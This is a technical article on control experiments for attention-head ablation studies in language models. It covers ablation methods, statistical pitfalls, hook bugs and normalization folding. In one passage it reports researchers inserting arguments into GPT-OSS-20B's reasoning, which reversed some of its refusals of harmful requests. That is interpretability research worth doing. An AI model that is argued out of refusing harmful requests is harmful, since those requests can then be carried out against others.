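# Sanity controls for attention-head experiments: paired items, baselines, parametric tasks and noise checks on attribution

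## What an attention-head experiment measures, and why it needs controls

An attention head is a small repeated unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use to test methods, has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their answers, often claim that particular heads perform specific functions, such as continuing a repeated phrase or finding a fact in a long document. They usually support such a claim by scoring the heads, then showing that the model does worse without the top-scoring ones. Sanity controls are additional measurements that check whether the same evidence would have appeared if the claim were false.

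Engineers use these claims to save memory. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes methods that keep the full text available only to the heads on a "retrieval" list. If the list is wrong, these methods discard text that the model needs.

### Anatomy of a head

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer takes in the vector at every token position, computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another.

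A head has two halves with separate weights. The query-key circuit determines where the head reads. At the current position $t$ the head computes a query vector, and at each available position $j$ a key vector; the dot products between the query and the keys, passed through a softmax, become attention weights $\alpha_{t,j}$, which are positive and sum to one. The output-value circuit determines what the head writes. At each position $j$ the head computes a value vector $v_j$ from the residual stream, and an output matrix $W_O$ converts that short vector (often 64 or 128 numbers) into one as long as the residual stream. The contribution of position $j$ to what head $h$ writes at position $t$ is therefore

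$$o^{h}_{t,j} = \alpha^{h}_{t,j}\, W^{h}_{O}\, v^{h}_{j},$$

attention weight times output matrix times value vector. Summing over all $j$ gives the head's whole output at that position, $a_{h,t}$.

The outputs of the heads in a layer add up. This is hard to see in most code, which stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is identical to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products. An experiment can therefore remove one head without changing the others in its layer. The removal does change the residual stream that later layers receive, so its effects spread from there.

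After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside a normalization step, the logit of token $y$ is the dot product of the final state with $u_y$, the row of the unembedding matrix for $y$. A softmax over all the logits gives the probabilities of the next token.

Two heads with the same attention weights can write different vectors, because their output-value circuits can differ. A plot of attention weights therefore shows where a head attends but not what it writes.

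### The standard experiment

Most head studies follow the same four steps:

1. Score every head in the model on a set of inputs, with a formula meant to capture the function of interest.
2. Rank the heads by score.
3. Ablate the top $k$, which means removing their contribution while the rest of the model runs as usual.
4. Measure the drop in performance, $\Delta(H) = M(f) - M(f_H)$, where $f$ is the intact model, $f_H$ the model without the head set $H$, and $M$ a measure such as accuracy.

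Retrieval heads are a good running example. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, gave them their name and the score that later work starts from. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test: a short passage with the answer (the needle) sits somewhere in a long irrelevant text, and the model has to reproduce it. A head earns credit for a generated token when two things hold at once. The input token with the head's highest attention weight must lie inside the needle, and it must be the same token as the one the model is generating. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens for which head $h$ earns credit and $k$ the set of tokens in the needle, the copy score is

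$$\text{copy score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that is credited with nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. (The $k$ in this formula is unrelated to the $k$ in "top $k$".) Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model: three needles, 20 text lengths and 10 insertion depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Between 3 and 6 percent of heads did, while 45 to 73 percent scored exactly zero. When they masked the top 50 heads, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered the score much less.

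The design has changed little since. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a Qwen model had to find the record at a given position in a list. Its accuracy was 10.9 percent after the 128 top-ranked heads were removed, and 98.1 percent after 128 random heads spread over the same layers were removed instead. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) used the same design on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also accepts images. Masking the top 5 percent of its heads, 58 in total, caused severe retrieval failures for both text and images.

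### Literal and non-literal retrieval

The copy score uses only the single most-attended token and ignores what the head writes. This works for literal retrieval, where the answer is a string to copy out, but less well for non-literal retrieval, where the model has to use the meaning of the needle. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for the non-literal case, with questions and needles that share as few words as possible. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example needle "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House". If the question is where Yuki lives, the model can copy the words that follow the name. If the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?", the model must connect the opera house with its city before it can answer "Yuki".

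The name does appear in the needle, so some head may still copy it at the end. But another head may attend to "Semper Opera House" and write a vector that raises the logit of "Yuki". This head gets no credit, because the attended token and the generated token differ. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) found that the best head's average copy score fell from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test to 0.03 on the non-literal benchmark. They kept only trials in which the model got most of the answer right, so the drop is due more to the scoring rule than to failed retrieval. To fix this, they scored each head by how much it adds to the answer's logit.

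Different scores meant to measure the same function can pick quite different heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) scored the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by how much attention flows from the question to the relevant passage. Only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also in the top 32 by copy score. Two random sets of that size would share one head on average, so the overlap is larger than chance, but a reader who saw only one of the lists couldn't tell how much of it depended on the choice of score.

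### Three ways to remove a head

"Ablation" covers several operations. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the common ones. For a head whose normal output on input $x$ is $a(x)$, the replacement is

- zero, in zero ablation;
- the average output over a reference set of inputs, $\mathbb{E}[a(x')]$, in mean ablation;
- the output on another input $x'$, drawn at random from that set, in resample ablation.

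In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) write the head's output as $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, a constant part plus a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation keeps $\mu$ and removes $\delta(x)$. In the same terms, resample ablation keeps $\mu$ and replaces $\delta(x)$ with the varying part from another input.

The choice matters because a replacement can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the head was carrying about the input, and this is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or create a combination of signals that never arose in training. A constant zero can easily create such a combination. To estimate how much spoofing adds, Li and Janson searched for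 the constant replacement that did the least harm and compared the resulting loss with the loss under the usual methods. They tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences such as "Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the loss under the least harmful constant was 11.1 percent of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0 percent of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7 percent of the loss under resampling. All of these replacements carry equally little information about the input, so the excess, which is nearly nine-tenths of the zero-ablation effect for the median component, must be spoofing.

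The gap between zero and mean ablation is not always so wide. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. Performance fell by 40.6 percent when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 percent when they were replaced with means, a difference within the spread between runs. Park and colleagues chose zero ablation partly because mean ablation had failed to separate their groups of heads in a pilot. Removing five "reasoning" heads and removing five comparison heads both lowered a model's score on a math benchmark from about 60 to about 50. They attribute this to the difficulty of building a suitable reference average for open-ended problems. That may be right, but the two groups may also have mattered about equally, with zero ablation separating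 them by spoofing. The pilot cannot distinguish between these explanations. Park and colleagues treat a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads in the sense that it does worse when they are completely switched off.

Published interventions also differ in where they act. Gema and colleagues replaced a head's query vector with an average one, so that the head no longer selected positions to read from by content but still produced an output. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* set the attention weights themselves to zero, which removes the head's output entirely. The two studies' numbers are therefore not directly comparable.

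### Why a ranking proves nothing by itself

Suppose a score measures nothing whatever, so that each head's value is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A model with 1,000 heads still has a best head. The expected value of the maximum of $n$ such draws is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. For $n = 1000$ this comes to about 3.2. A head picked in advance would reach that value by luck about six times in ten thousand, and in a paper it would look like a discovery. Here it is what the winner of a lottery looks like. The best 50 heads average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and even the fiftieth sits at about 1.6. To be surprising at the usual 5 percent level, the top head of 1,000 would have to exceed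 3.9.

Real scores do not follow this model exactly. Copy scores cluster at zero and have a long right tail, and noise with heavier tails would produce even higher top scores. In many current transformers, several heads share the same keys and values, which correlates their scores and slightly lowers the expected maximum. In either case, ranking alone still cannot distinguish the top heads from noise. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, calls on statisticians to develop multiple-testing procedures for interpretability work that screens thousands of units at once.

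Selecting the top-scoring heads inflates their scores even when the scores measure something real. Suppose the true differences between heads and the measurement noise each have variance 1. The top 50 of 1,000 heads will then average about 2.9, half of it from noise, and the same heads will average about 1.5 on fresh inputs. Scoring the heads again on new inputs reveals this inflation. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, did so for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.974). Sampling noise cannot explain a ranking that stable, but the ranking could still reflect the wrong property. Huang could not show that the top five heads served copying in particular.

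### What else could explain the result

Six explanations other than the head's function can account for a high score followed by a steep drop, although these results look like strong evidence for that function.

The most mundane problem is faulty code, which may not remove what its author thinks it removes. Huang audited an existing implementation and found that it blanked part of a layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together, so it didn't remove any particular head. The code still ran without errors and returned a ranking.

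General damage is harder to spot. Some heads support nearly everything a model does, and some models tolerate very little interference. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that random sets of heads in the small model GPT-Neo, matched by layer to the selected set, reached 97.1 percent on its measure of ablation damage, so it treats GPT-Neo as a caveat rather than as evidence. Park and colleagues found that removing the heads they had picked out for a trivia task from a 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced the score on every math and science benchmark to zero, while removing the heads they had picked out for reasoning lowered scores by 1.5 to 10 points. Someone who had tested only the trivia heads, and only on mathematics, could have mistaken them for heads specialized in mathematics.

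The effect of a head's layer can also be mistaken for evidence of its function. An early head's output passes through all the later layers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of earlier ablation work, reports that removing early heads causes cascading failures, while removing late heads has more local effects. A score may also favor early or late heads for reasons unrelated to the function. Four of Huang's top five heads were in the first two of twelve layers. Gema and colleagues found that the highest-scoring groups of heads in Qwen3-8B were all in layers 29 to 34 of 36, and they acknowledge that their formula tends to give larger values near the output. If the selected heads cluster like this, comparing them with heads from throughout the model partly compares layers.

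A study that contrasts two tasks has to account for their difficulty, because removing heads may make a model fail a task it only just manages but not an easier one. With eight random heads removed, the Gemma model in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* still scored 87.9 percent at finding a record by its position but only 53.6 percent at counting the members of a category. Because those heads were chosen at random, the gap is not evidence that they specialize in counting. If the heads had been selected, the same gap could easily be mistaken for specialization.

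Circular selection comes in two forms. The simpler one is to pick heads and test them on the same inputs, so a head that was picked by chance may do well on the test by the same chance. Wu and colleagues avoided this by writing new needles for the masking experiment. The second form can occur even with new inputs. If a score selects heads that raise the correct answer's logit, removing them will lower that logit almost by definition, whether or not they retrieve anything.

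The remaining problem is noise, which can affect the outcome as well as the score. As part of the evidence that their reasoning heads matter, Park and colleagues cite a fall from 30.0 to 26.6 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after removing them. That year's two papers contain 30 problems in total, so the fall amounts to one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, removing the corresponding heads raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, so a plausible story about the heads doesn't help to tell signal from noise.

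## Checking that the code and the outcome measure do what they claim

### Where to cut

The faulty ablation code that Huang found is easy to write. Researchers usually intervene on a model through hooks, functions that the software calls at a chosen point in the computation and that can read or overwrite the numbers there. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads produces 64 numbers per token, or 768 in total. These stay in separate slices until the output projection, which mixes them so that every number in the attention block's output combines all 12 heads. But that output is an obvious point to hook, and it also has 768 numbers per token, so a researcher can mistake its first 64 numbers for the first head, the next 64 for the second, and so on. The software reports no error because the sizes match.

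A layer with two heads is enough to show the problem. Suppose each head produces one number, $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the residual stream is two numbers wide. The output matrix has one column per head:

$$W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Head 1 writes $2 \cdot (1, 3) = (2, 6)$, head 2 writes $1 \cdot (2, -1) = (2, -1)$, and the block returns their sum, $(4, 5)$. Setting $z_1$ to zero before the multiplication leaves $(2, -1)$, which is what head 2 wrote. Setting the first number of the output to zero instead leaves $(0, 5)$. This deletes part of what head 2 wrote and keeps the 6 that head 1 wrote into the second position.

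The error can reverse a conclusion. If the unembedding row of some token is $(1, -1)$, the intact layer adds $-1$ to that token's logit. With head 1 correctly removed, the layer adds 3, so head 1 was lowering the logit. With the faulty cut, the layer adds $-5$, so head 1 seems to have been raising it.

Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and compared the effects on a copying task. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two lists of the top five heads had no head in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap. The error can therefore be severe, but two small, related models are not enough to estimate how common it is in published work.

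The remedy is to hook the input of the output projection instead. *The Hook System*, from the documentation of the widely used TransformerLens library, gives an example that zeroes head 3 at `hook_z`. The head number is a separate index there, so nobody has to work out slices by hand. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also replaces a head's slice immediately before the projection.

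Before the experiment, Huang's code runs tests on a small GPT-2 configuration. They check that the corrected hook zeroes only the requested head's slice of the projection input, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. Another test confirms that the faulty hook changes the logits without changing the projection input, so a change in the logits is not evidence that the right head was removed.

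Other checks test whether instrumenting a model has changed its behavior. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, rewrote the attention function of a 421-million-parameter text classifier so that they could block attention between chosen tokens. On 48 inputs, the original and rewritten versions gave the same top answers, and their logits differed by at most 0.00006. Copying a layer's own activations back into it changed nothing, and every head's attention weights summed to one. These checks take little effort and are worth running, but the faulty GPT-2 hook could pass all of them, because none tests whether an intervention reaches its intended target.

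The model itself can also be faulty. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, list five bugs from their own project. The most serious was an unfilled attention parameter in a version of OLMo-3 adapted to their measuring software. They caught it with a simple test that checks whether different prompts produce different activations at the last token. The activations were bit-for-bit identical, so any analysis of that model would have been meaningless.

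### Whether the parts add up to the whole

Many studies score heads without removing them. They credit each component with what it writes along a direction $u$ in the residual stream. If $u$ is the unembedding row of an answer token, this is direct logit attribution. The residual stream is a running sum, so the credits should add up to what is actually there. Let $e$ be the token embedding, $a_h$ the output of head $h$, $m_l$ the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer $l$, the block that processes each position separately, and $x$ the residual stream at the layer where the experimenter measures it. The ratio

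$$R = \frac{u \cdot e + \sum_h u \cdot a_h + \sum_l u \cdot m_l}{u \cdot x}$$

should then equal 1. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, computed such a ratio for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and got 3.05.

The cause was a normalization step, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Most current models normalize what goes into an attention block. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo-3's predecessor, describes a different order, in which the model normalizes what comes out:

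$$\text{usual: } h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad \text{OLMo 2: } h = x + \text{RMSNorm}(\text{Attention}(x)).$$

OLMo-3 largely follows the same design, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). These models transform the heads' raw outputs before adding them to the residual stream, so an attribution that uses the raw outputs leaves out that transformation.

The correction, called folding in the normalization, takes a few lines of algebra. At one token, let $A = \sum_h a_h$ be the raw output of the attention block, with $d$ components $A_i$. RMSNorm divides $A$ by its root mean square $r$ and multiplies each component by a learned gain $\gamma$:

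$$\text{RMSNorm}(A) = \frac{\gamma}{r} \odot A, \qquad r = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i A_i^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication component by component and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Once the model has run, $r$ is just a number, the same for every head in the layer. The factor $g = \gamma / r$ can therefore move inside the sum:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(A) = g \odot \sum_h a_h = \sum_h g \odot a_h.$$

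Head $h$ really writes $g \odot a_h$. The $r$ must come from the whole block's output, because separately normalized heads would no longer sum to the whole. The same fold applies to the MLP blocks, with their own $r$ and $\gamma$. Reblitz-Richardson's ratio fell from 3.05 to 0.9999 with the fold. As a cross-check, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a companion paper, reports a ratio of 1.0008 for Llama-3.1, which normalizes only inputs and needs no fold.

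Dividing every score by 3.05 would not have fixed the analysis, because $g$ differs across layers and components. The fold raised the MLPs' share of the write from 0.23 to 0.384. A ranking that compares heads across layers could change just as much.

Reblitz-Richardson's original test accepted any ratio above 0.90, so a ratio of 3.05 passed. A lower limit catches components missing from the sum, but not components counted twice or credited at the wrong scale, since both errors can raise the ratio. The revised test accepts only ratios between 0.90 and 1.10.

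The ratio can be exactly 1 even when the code has errors. Swapping the labels of two heads leaves the sum unchanged, and errors of opposite sign can cancel. When $u \cdot x$ is close to zero, even harmless discrepancies change the ratio a lot. Comparing whole vectors layer by layer is stricter than comparing one number at the end, but it doesn't catch swapped labels either.

The metric used to check the code can itself be flawed. Zavattari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses the residual stream as a sum of learned features, and got a reconstruction error of 8.65. An audit showed that their software had transformed the residual stream into a form the autoencoder was never trained on. Fixing this only lowered the error to 8.58. Their formula divided by the variance between inputs, and the inputs came in nearly identical pairs, so the result was large whether or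 not the code was right. Reblitz-Richardson's ratio is more convincing because it changed to the expected value once the fault was fixed.

Normalization after the block also affects ablation. In the same two-head layer, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the raw output $(4, 5)$ has a root mean square of 4.53, so after normalization head 1 writes $(0.44, 1.33)$ and head 2 writes $(0.44, -0.22)$. Without head 1, the raw output is $(2, -1)$, its root mean square falls to 1.58, and head 2's write grows to $(1.26, -0.63)$. The first number in the layer's output therefore rises from 0.88 to 1.26, although head 1 had been adding 0.44 to it. An experimenter can remove one head without changing what the others in its layer write only if the model does not normalize the block's output. In models that do, attribution and ablation can disagree about a head even when both are coded correctly.

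Model families other than OLMo are also affected. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B as models that normalize both the input and output of every block.

### Room for the outcome to change

A correctly implemented ablation can still show no effect if the outcome measure cannot change. In Huang's copying task, the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to predict the fourth. GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of 200 examples right. On sums of two numbers from 1 to 20, it got 0.0 percent. No ablation can lower that arithmetic score, and the copying score will fall only if the damage is large enough to make a wrong word the model's top prediction.

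Accuracy records only whether the correct token has the highest probability. Huang therefore ranked the heads by their effect on the log-probability of the correct answer,

$$\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{input}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the answer's tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a loss of 0.1 nats means that the probability falls by about 10 percent. On the copying task the average was $-0.83$ nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44 percent. So the model was right nearly every time without being at all certain. Removing one of Huang's top five heads cost 0.41 nats on average. A loss of that size would take a probability of 44 percent down to 29 percent, which may still be the highest in the vocabulary. Accuracy could miss an effect like this completely.

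On the arithmetic task, the average log-probability was $-7.44$ nats, a probability of about 0.06 percent. This number can also move in either direction, but it is harder to interpret. A model that never gets a sum right has little addition ability for an ablation to remove, so a change in the log-probability may only mean that its guesses have become more or less spread out. The task is therefore a weak test of whether the heads serve copying in particular.

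Log-probability also has a ceiling. If the probability of the right answer falls from 99.9 to 99 percent, the log-probability drops by only 0.009 nats, although the odds of a wrong answer have risen tenfold. When a model is nearly certain, the difference between the logits of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer is a more sensitive measure.

When a model can get answers right by guessing, the floor for accuracy is above zero. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how far accuracy fell when they removed the components most important for a task. One task was to evaluate expressions such as "true and (false or true)", where guessing is right half the time. Gemma 2 2B had a baseline of 51 percent, and removing its most important components had almost no effect, as expected for a model already near chance. The same model scored 64 percent on the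 separate examples used to find the components. The baseline therefore has to come from the items on which the ablation is scored.

Confidence intervals do not always show how uncertain a result is. Huang's 95 percent interval for the arithmetic score runs from 0.0 to 0.0 because the bootstrap draws new samples from the observed results, which were 200 zeros. A rule of thumb for such cases puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of trials, here 1.5 percent. With few trials, the limit is much higher. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into the reasoning of the model GPT-OSS-20B. Arguments that a harmless request was harmful turned 7 out of 7 answers into refusals, while arguments in the other direction reversed 0 out of 7 refusals of harmful requests. The bootstrap interval had zero width, but 0 out of 7 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 43 percent. The harmful requests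 had also started at the ceiling for refusal, while the harmless ones had plenty of room to move. These results therefore did not establish that the model could only be pushed towards refusing, as it had seemed. With a graded series of arguments, the strongest reversed 6 out of 10 refusals.

The simplest remedy is to change the task's difficulty, where the task allows it. Reblitz-Richardson recommends a range of items, including some that the model gets right about half the time. In a needle test, an experimenter could lengthen the text or make the question less literal until the intact model starts to make mistakes.

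The scoring code is part of the outcome measure too. In one of the bugs that Zavattari and colleagues report, the program kept reading past the end of the model's turn and added the next speaker's label to the answer. Correct answers then failed to match the expected format, so the unmodified model scored too low and every modified version looked better by comparison. They found the bug because the evaluation did not reproduce the unmodified model's earlier behavior. A head study can use the same check by confirming that the intact model reproduces a known result before anyone reads the ablated scores.

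### A second outcome that should move

When an intervention has no effect or an erratic one, the intervention or the outcome measure may be faulty. Measuring a second outcome that the same intervention should change can help identify which one is.

Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from the model's run on one request into its run on a closely matched request, and measured how far this shifted an internal signal of refusal. On OLMo-3 the shift was small and consistent, averaging $-0.083$. On Llama-3.1 it was erratic, with a median of $+0.029$, a standard deviation of 0.31, and a sign that changed from one pair to the next. This scatter did not come from a bug in the copying, because the same copying consistently shifted a second signal, for the model's judgment of the request, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. It arose because Llama already refused 83 to 100 percent of these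 requests, which left the refusal signal no room to change. In line with this, the scatter grew with the severity of the requests.

Without the baseline refusal rate, the argument would be weaker. A working second outcome shows that the intervention does something, but it is equally compatible with the first outcome being truly unaffected. It takes separate evidence of a floor or ceiling to choose between the two. Reblitz-Richardson also used the check to avoid wasted work: a calculation from saved data showed that no feasible number of extra examples would settle the matter on the saturated outcome. (How large an effect a study can detect is a separate question, which comes up again with known positives.)

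For head ablation, the second outcome could be the log-probability of the answer, if accuracy is the main measure, or accuracy on an easier version of the task. The experimenter should choose it before seeing any results, because with enough outcomes one will move by chance. A more sensitive measure is not necessarily more specific. In the GPT-OSS experiment, Reblitz-Richardson also tracked a continuous signal, which moved steadily towards compliance as the arguments grew stronger. But in a control, about one random direction in five moved just as far, so only the change in the model's answers counted as evidence.

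### Zeros or averages

The last choice in setting up an ablation is what to replace the head's output with. Using zero is prone to spoofing, which is harm done by the replacement value itself. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains how this could make an irrelevant head look important. Later components read from the same residual stream, and without the head's usual contribution they may receive inputs unlike any they were trained on. The study cut models down to the parts needed for one task, and zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

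Mean ablation is gentler than zero ablation because it keeps the head's constant part, but it can hide differences that zero ablation would show. Suppose head A outputs 9 or 11 depending on the input, and head B outputs 0 or 2. Replacing each with its average, 10 for A and 1 for B, shifts both by 1, so the two heads look equally important. Replacing them with zero shifts A by 9 or 11 and B by at most 2, so A looks far more important. Both heads carry the same information about the input, and the difference comes entirely from A's larger constant part. The rest of the model may well depend on that part, even though it is the same for every input.

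This is one possible reason why mean ablation failed to separate the two groups of heads in Park and colleagues' pilot. Their notation for a head's output, $\mu + \delta(x)$, makes their own explanation, an unsuitable reference average, more precise. If the replacement is an average $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ from a reference set unlike the test inputs, the change is

$$\mu_{\text{ref}} - a(x) = (\mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu) - \delta(x).$$

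The last term is the information the experimenter meant to remove. The term in brackets is an error that can arise for any head, whatever it does, and a large error can hide the difference between groups.

Zero ablation separated the two groups of heads in their main experiment, but this does not necessarily mean it measured the right difference between them. On the AMC, a mathematics competition, it separated them in the wrong direction. The intact 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 66.2, compared with 59.0 without the "reasoning" heads and 53.0 without the comparison heads, which Park and colleagues had taken from the model before its reasoning training. The reasoning heads mattered more on the two AIME competitions, but the comparison heads mattered more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

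The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter less on short, uniform tasks. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments, on six tasks and five models, with averages computed separately for each token position from altered versions of the same task's inputs. The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97, and their conclusions held under both. This is only partly evidence about heads, because their method also selects MLP blocks, which made up more than 90 percent of the selected components in the Gemma models under one of their two scoring methods. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* removed only heads, and the results of zero and mean ablation were as close on arithmetic as on GSM8K, with performance falling by 60.2 percent with zeros and by 55.4 percent with averages.

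Even in a simple setting, the result of removing attention heads can depend on what replaces their outputs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads, which take over when others are removed, in GPT-2 small on a task of completing sentences with the right name. A ranking based on removing heads one at a time scored 0.603 on the study's measure when zeros replaced each head's output, 0.691 with outputs from other inputs, 0.699 with random noise of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with averages.

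Replacing a component's output with its output on another input, as in resample ablation, can give the model false information (spoofing) as well as delete information. Li and Janson illustrate this drawback with a two-input example. Suppose a model can distinguish input $x$ from input $x'$ only through one component. If the ablation only deleted this information, the model would assign each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$. If the component instead outputs its value for $x'$ when the input is $x$, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite.

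A study that replaces a head's output with an average should say what the average is taken over. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses a different average for each outcome. For learning from examples in the prompt, it uses the head's average output at the last token over 29 such tasks. For predicting ordinary web text, it uses the head's average output on natural text. Khan and colleagues used averages for their main results and zeros as a robustness check. Running both takes little extra work, and if a head's importance depends on the replacement, the first things to examine are the constant part of the head's output and the choice of reference texts.

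## Paired items: cancelling what the two conditions share

When an ablation makes an answer less likely, part of the drop may come from losing what the heads did for that question, and part from a disturbance that would affect any question. A paired item helps separate the two. It consists of two inputs, or two interventions on the same input, that differ in one factor. The experimenter subtracts one score from the other, which cancels whatever affects both equally.

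### Building a pair

A needle test can compare a text containing the needle with a copy in which a neutral passage of the same token length replaces it. Deleting the needle instead would shorten the text and shift every later passage. Even with the replacement, only the text with the needle contains the words of the answer, and their presence alone can make the model more likely to produce them.

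*Memory as a cache* (2026) measured this last effect in small language models. Each needle contained a key and a value, and the model had to give the value when the key came up again at the end. The needle's presence alone shifted the value's log-probability by 0.25 nats on average, and by up to 1.0 in some conditions. The study therefore left the needle in and compared the value's log-probability after the matching key with its log-probability after a non-matching key. In texts four times as long as those in training, with the needle as far away as possible, the matching key raised the log-probability by only 0.15 to 0.20 nats more than a non-matching key in an ordinary transformer. The needle's presence had an average effect of 0.17 nats at that length, so anyone comparing texts with and without the needle could easily have mistaken one effect for the other.

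One useful design keeps the text the same and changes the question. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) gave a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) a strip of six comic panels and asked about each panel in turn. They scored each head by its attention to the panel being asked about, averaged over the six questions. A head whose attention doesn't depend on the question can score at most one sixth, because its attention to the six panels cannot add up to more than one. Averaging reduces the effect of this constant attention but doesn't remove it, whereas subtracting each panel's average attention under the other five questions would cancel it.

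Two more kinds of pair come up below. One keeps the question the same and swaps an image that contains the answer for one that does not. The other keeps the input and the set of heads the same, and forces those heads to attend to either the correct region or a wrong one.

The factor that changes between paired items determines what the experiment tests. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) alters multiple-choice prompts in two ways, swapping either the letter of the correct answer or its content. A head that carries only the letter should matter only for the first swap. If both changed at once, there would be no way to tell which one the head carries. The same problem can arise when two questions share one text. In an example from Gema and colleagues, the literal question about a needle has the answer "Eiffel Tower" and the non-literal one "Yuki". These answers differ in length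 and in how common they are, so a difference in log-probability would not be due to the type of retrieval alone.

### Why the difference is less noisy

Suppose item $i$ scores $a_i = m_i + r_i$ in one condition and $b_i = m_i$ in the other, apart from noise. Here $m_i$ is everything the conditions share, such as the difficulty of the item and any general damage, and $r_i$ is the effect of interest. The difference $a_i - b_i$ leaves only $r_i$. Its variance is

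$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b).$$

The covariance is usually positive for paired items, because an item that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the other. It would be zero if the two conditions used unrelated items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this formula to compare two models on the same questions, and the formula applies equally to two conditions of one model.

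Take scores with a standard deviation of 0.20 in each condition and a correlation of 0.8. Each variance is 0.04, and the covariance is $0.8 \times 0.20 \times 0.20 = 0.032$. The variance of the paired difference is then $0.04 + 0.04 - 0.064 = 0.016$, compared with 0.08 for unrelated items. Miller also gives the number of items needed to detect a true difference $\delta$. In its simplest form it is

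$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\mathrm{Var}}{\delta^2},$$

where the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5 percent false-positive rate and an 80 percent chance of detection. To detect a difference of 0.05, the experimenter needs 51 pairs, or 102 scores. Without pairing it takes 252 items in each condition, or 504 scores. When the two variances are equal, pairing cuts the number of items by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation: 5 in this example, 2 at a correlation of 0.5, and nothing at zero.

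Subtracting a control can also add noise. The difference $a - b$ has a smaller variance than $a$ alone only if $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$ exceeds $\mathrm{Var}(b)$, which for equal variances means a correlation above 0.5. A weakly correlated control may still be worth subtracting because it can remove a bias, but it widens the interval.

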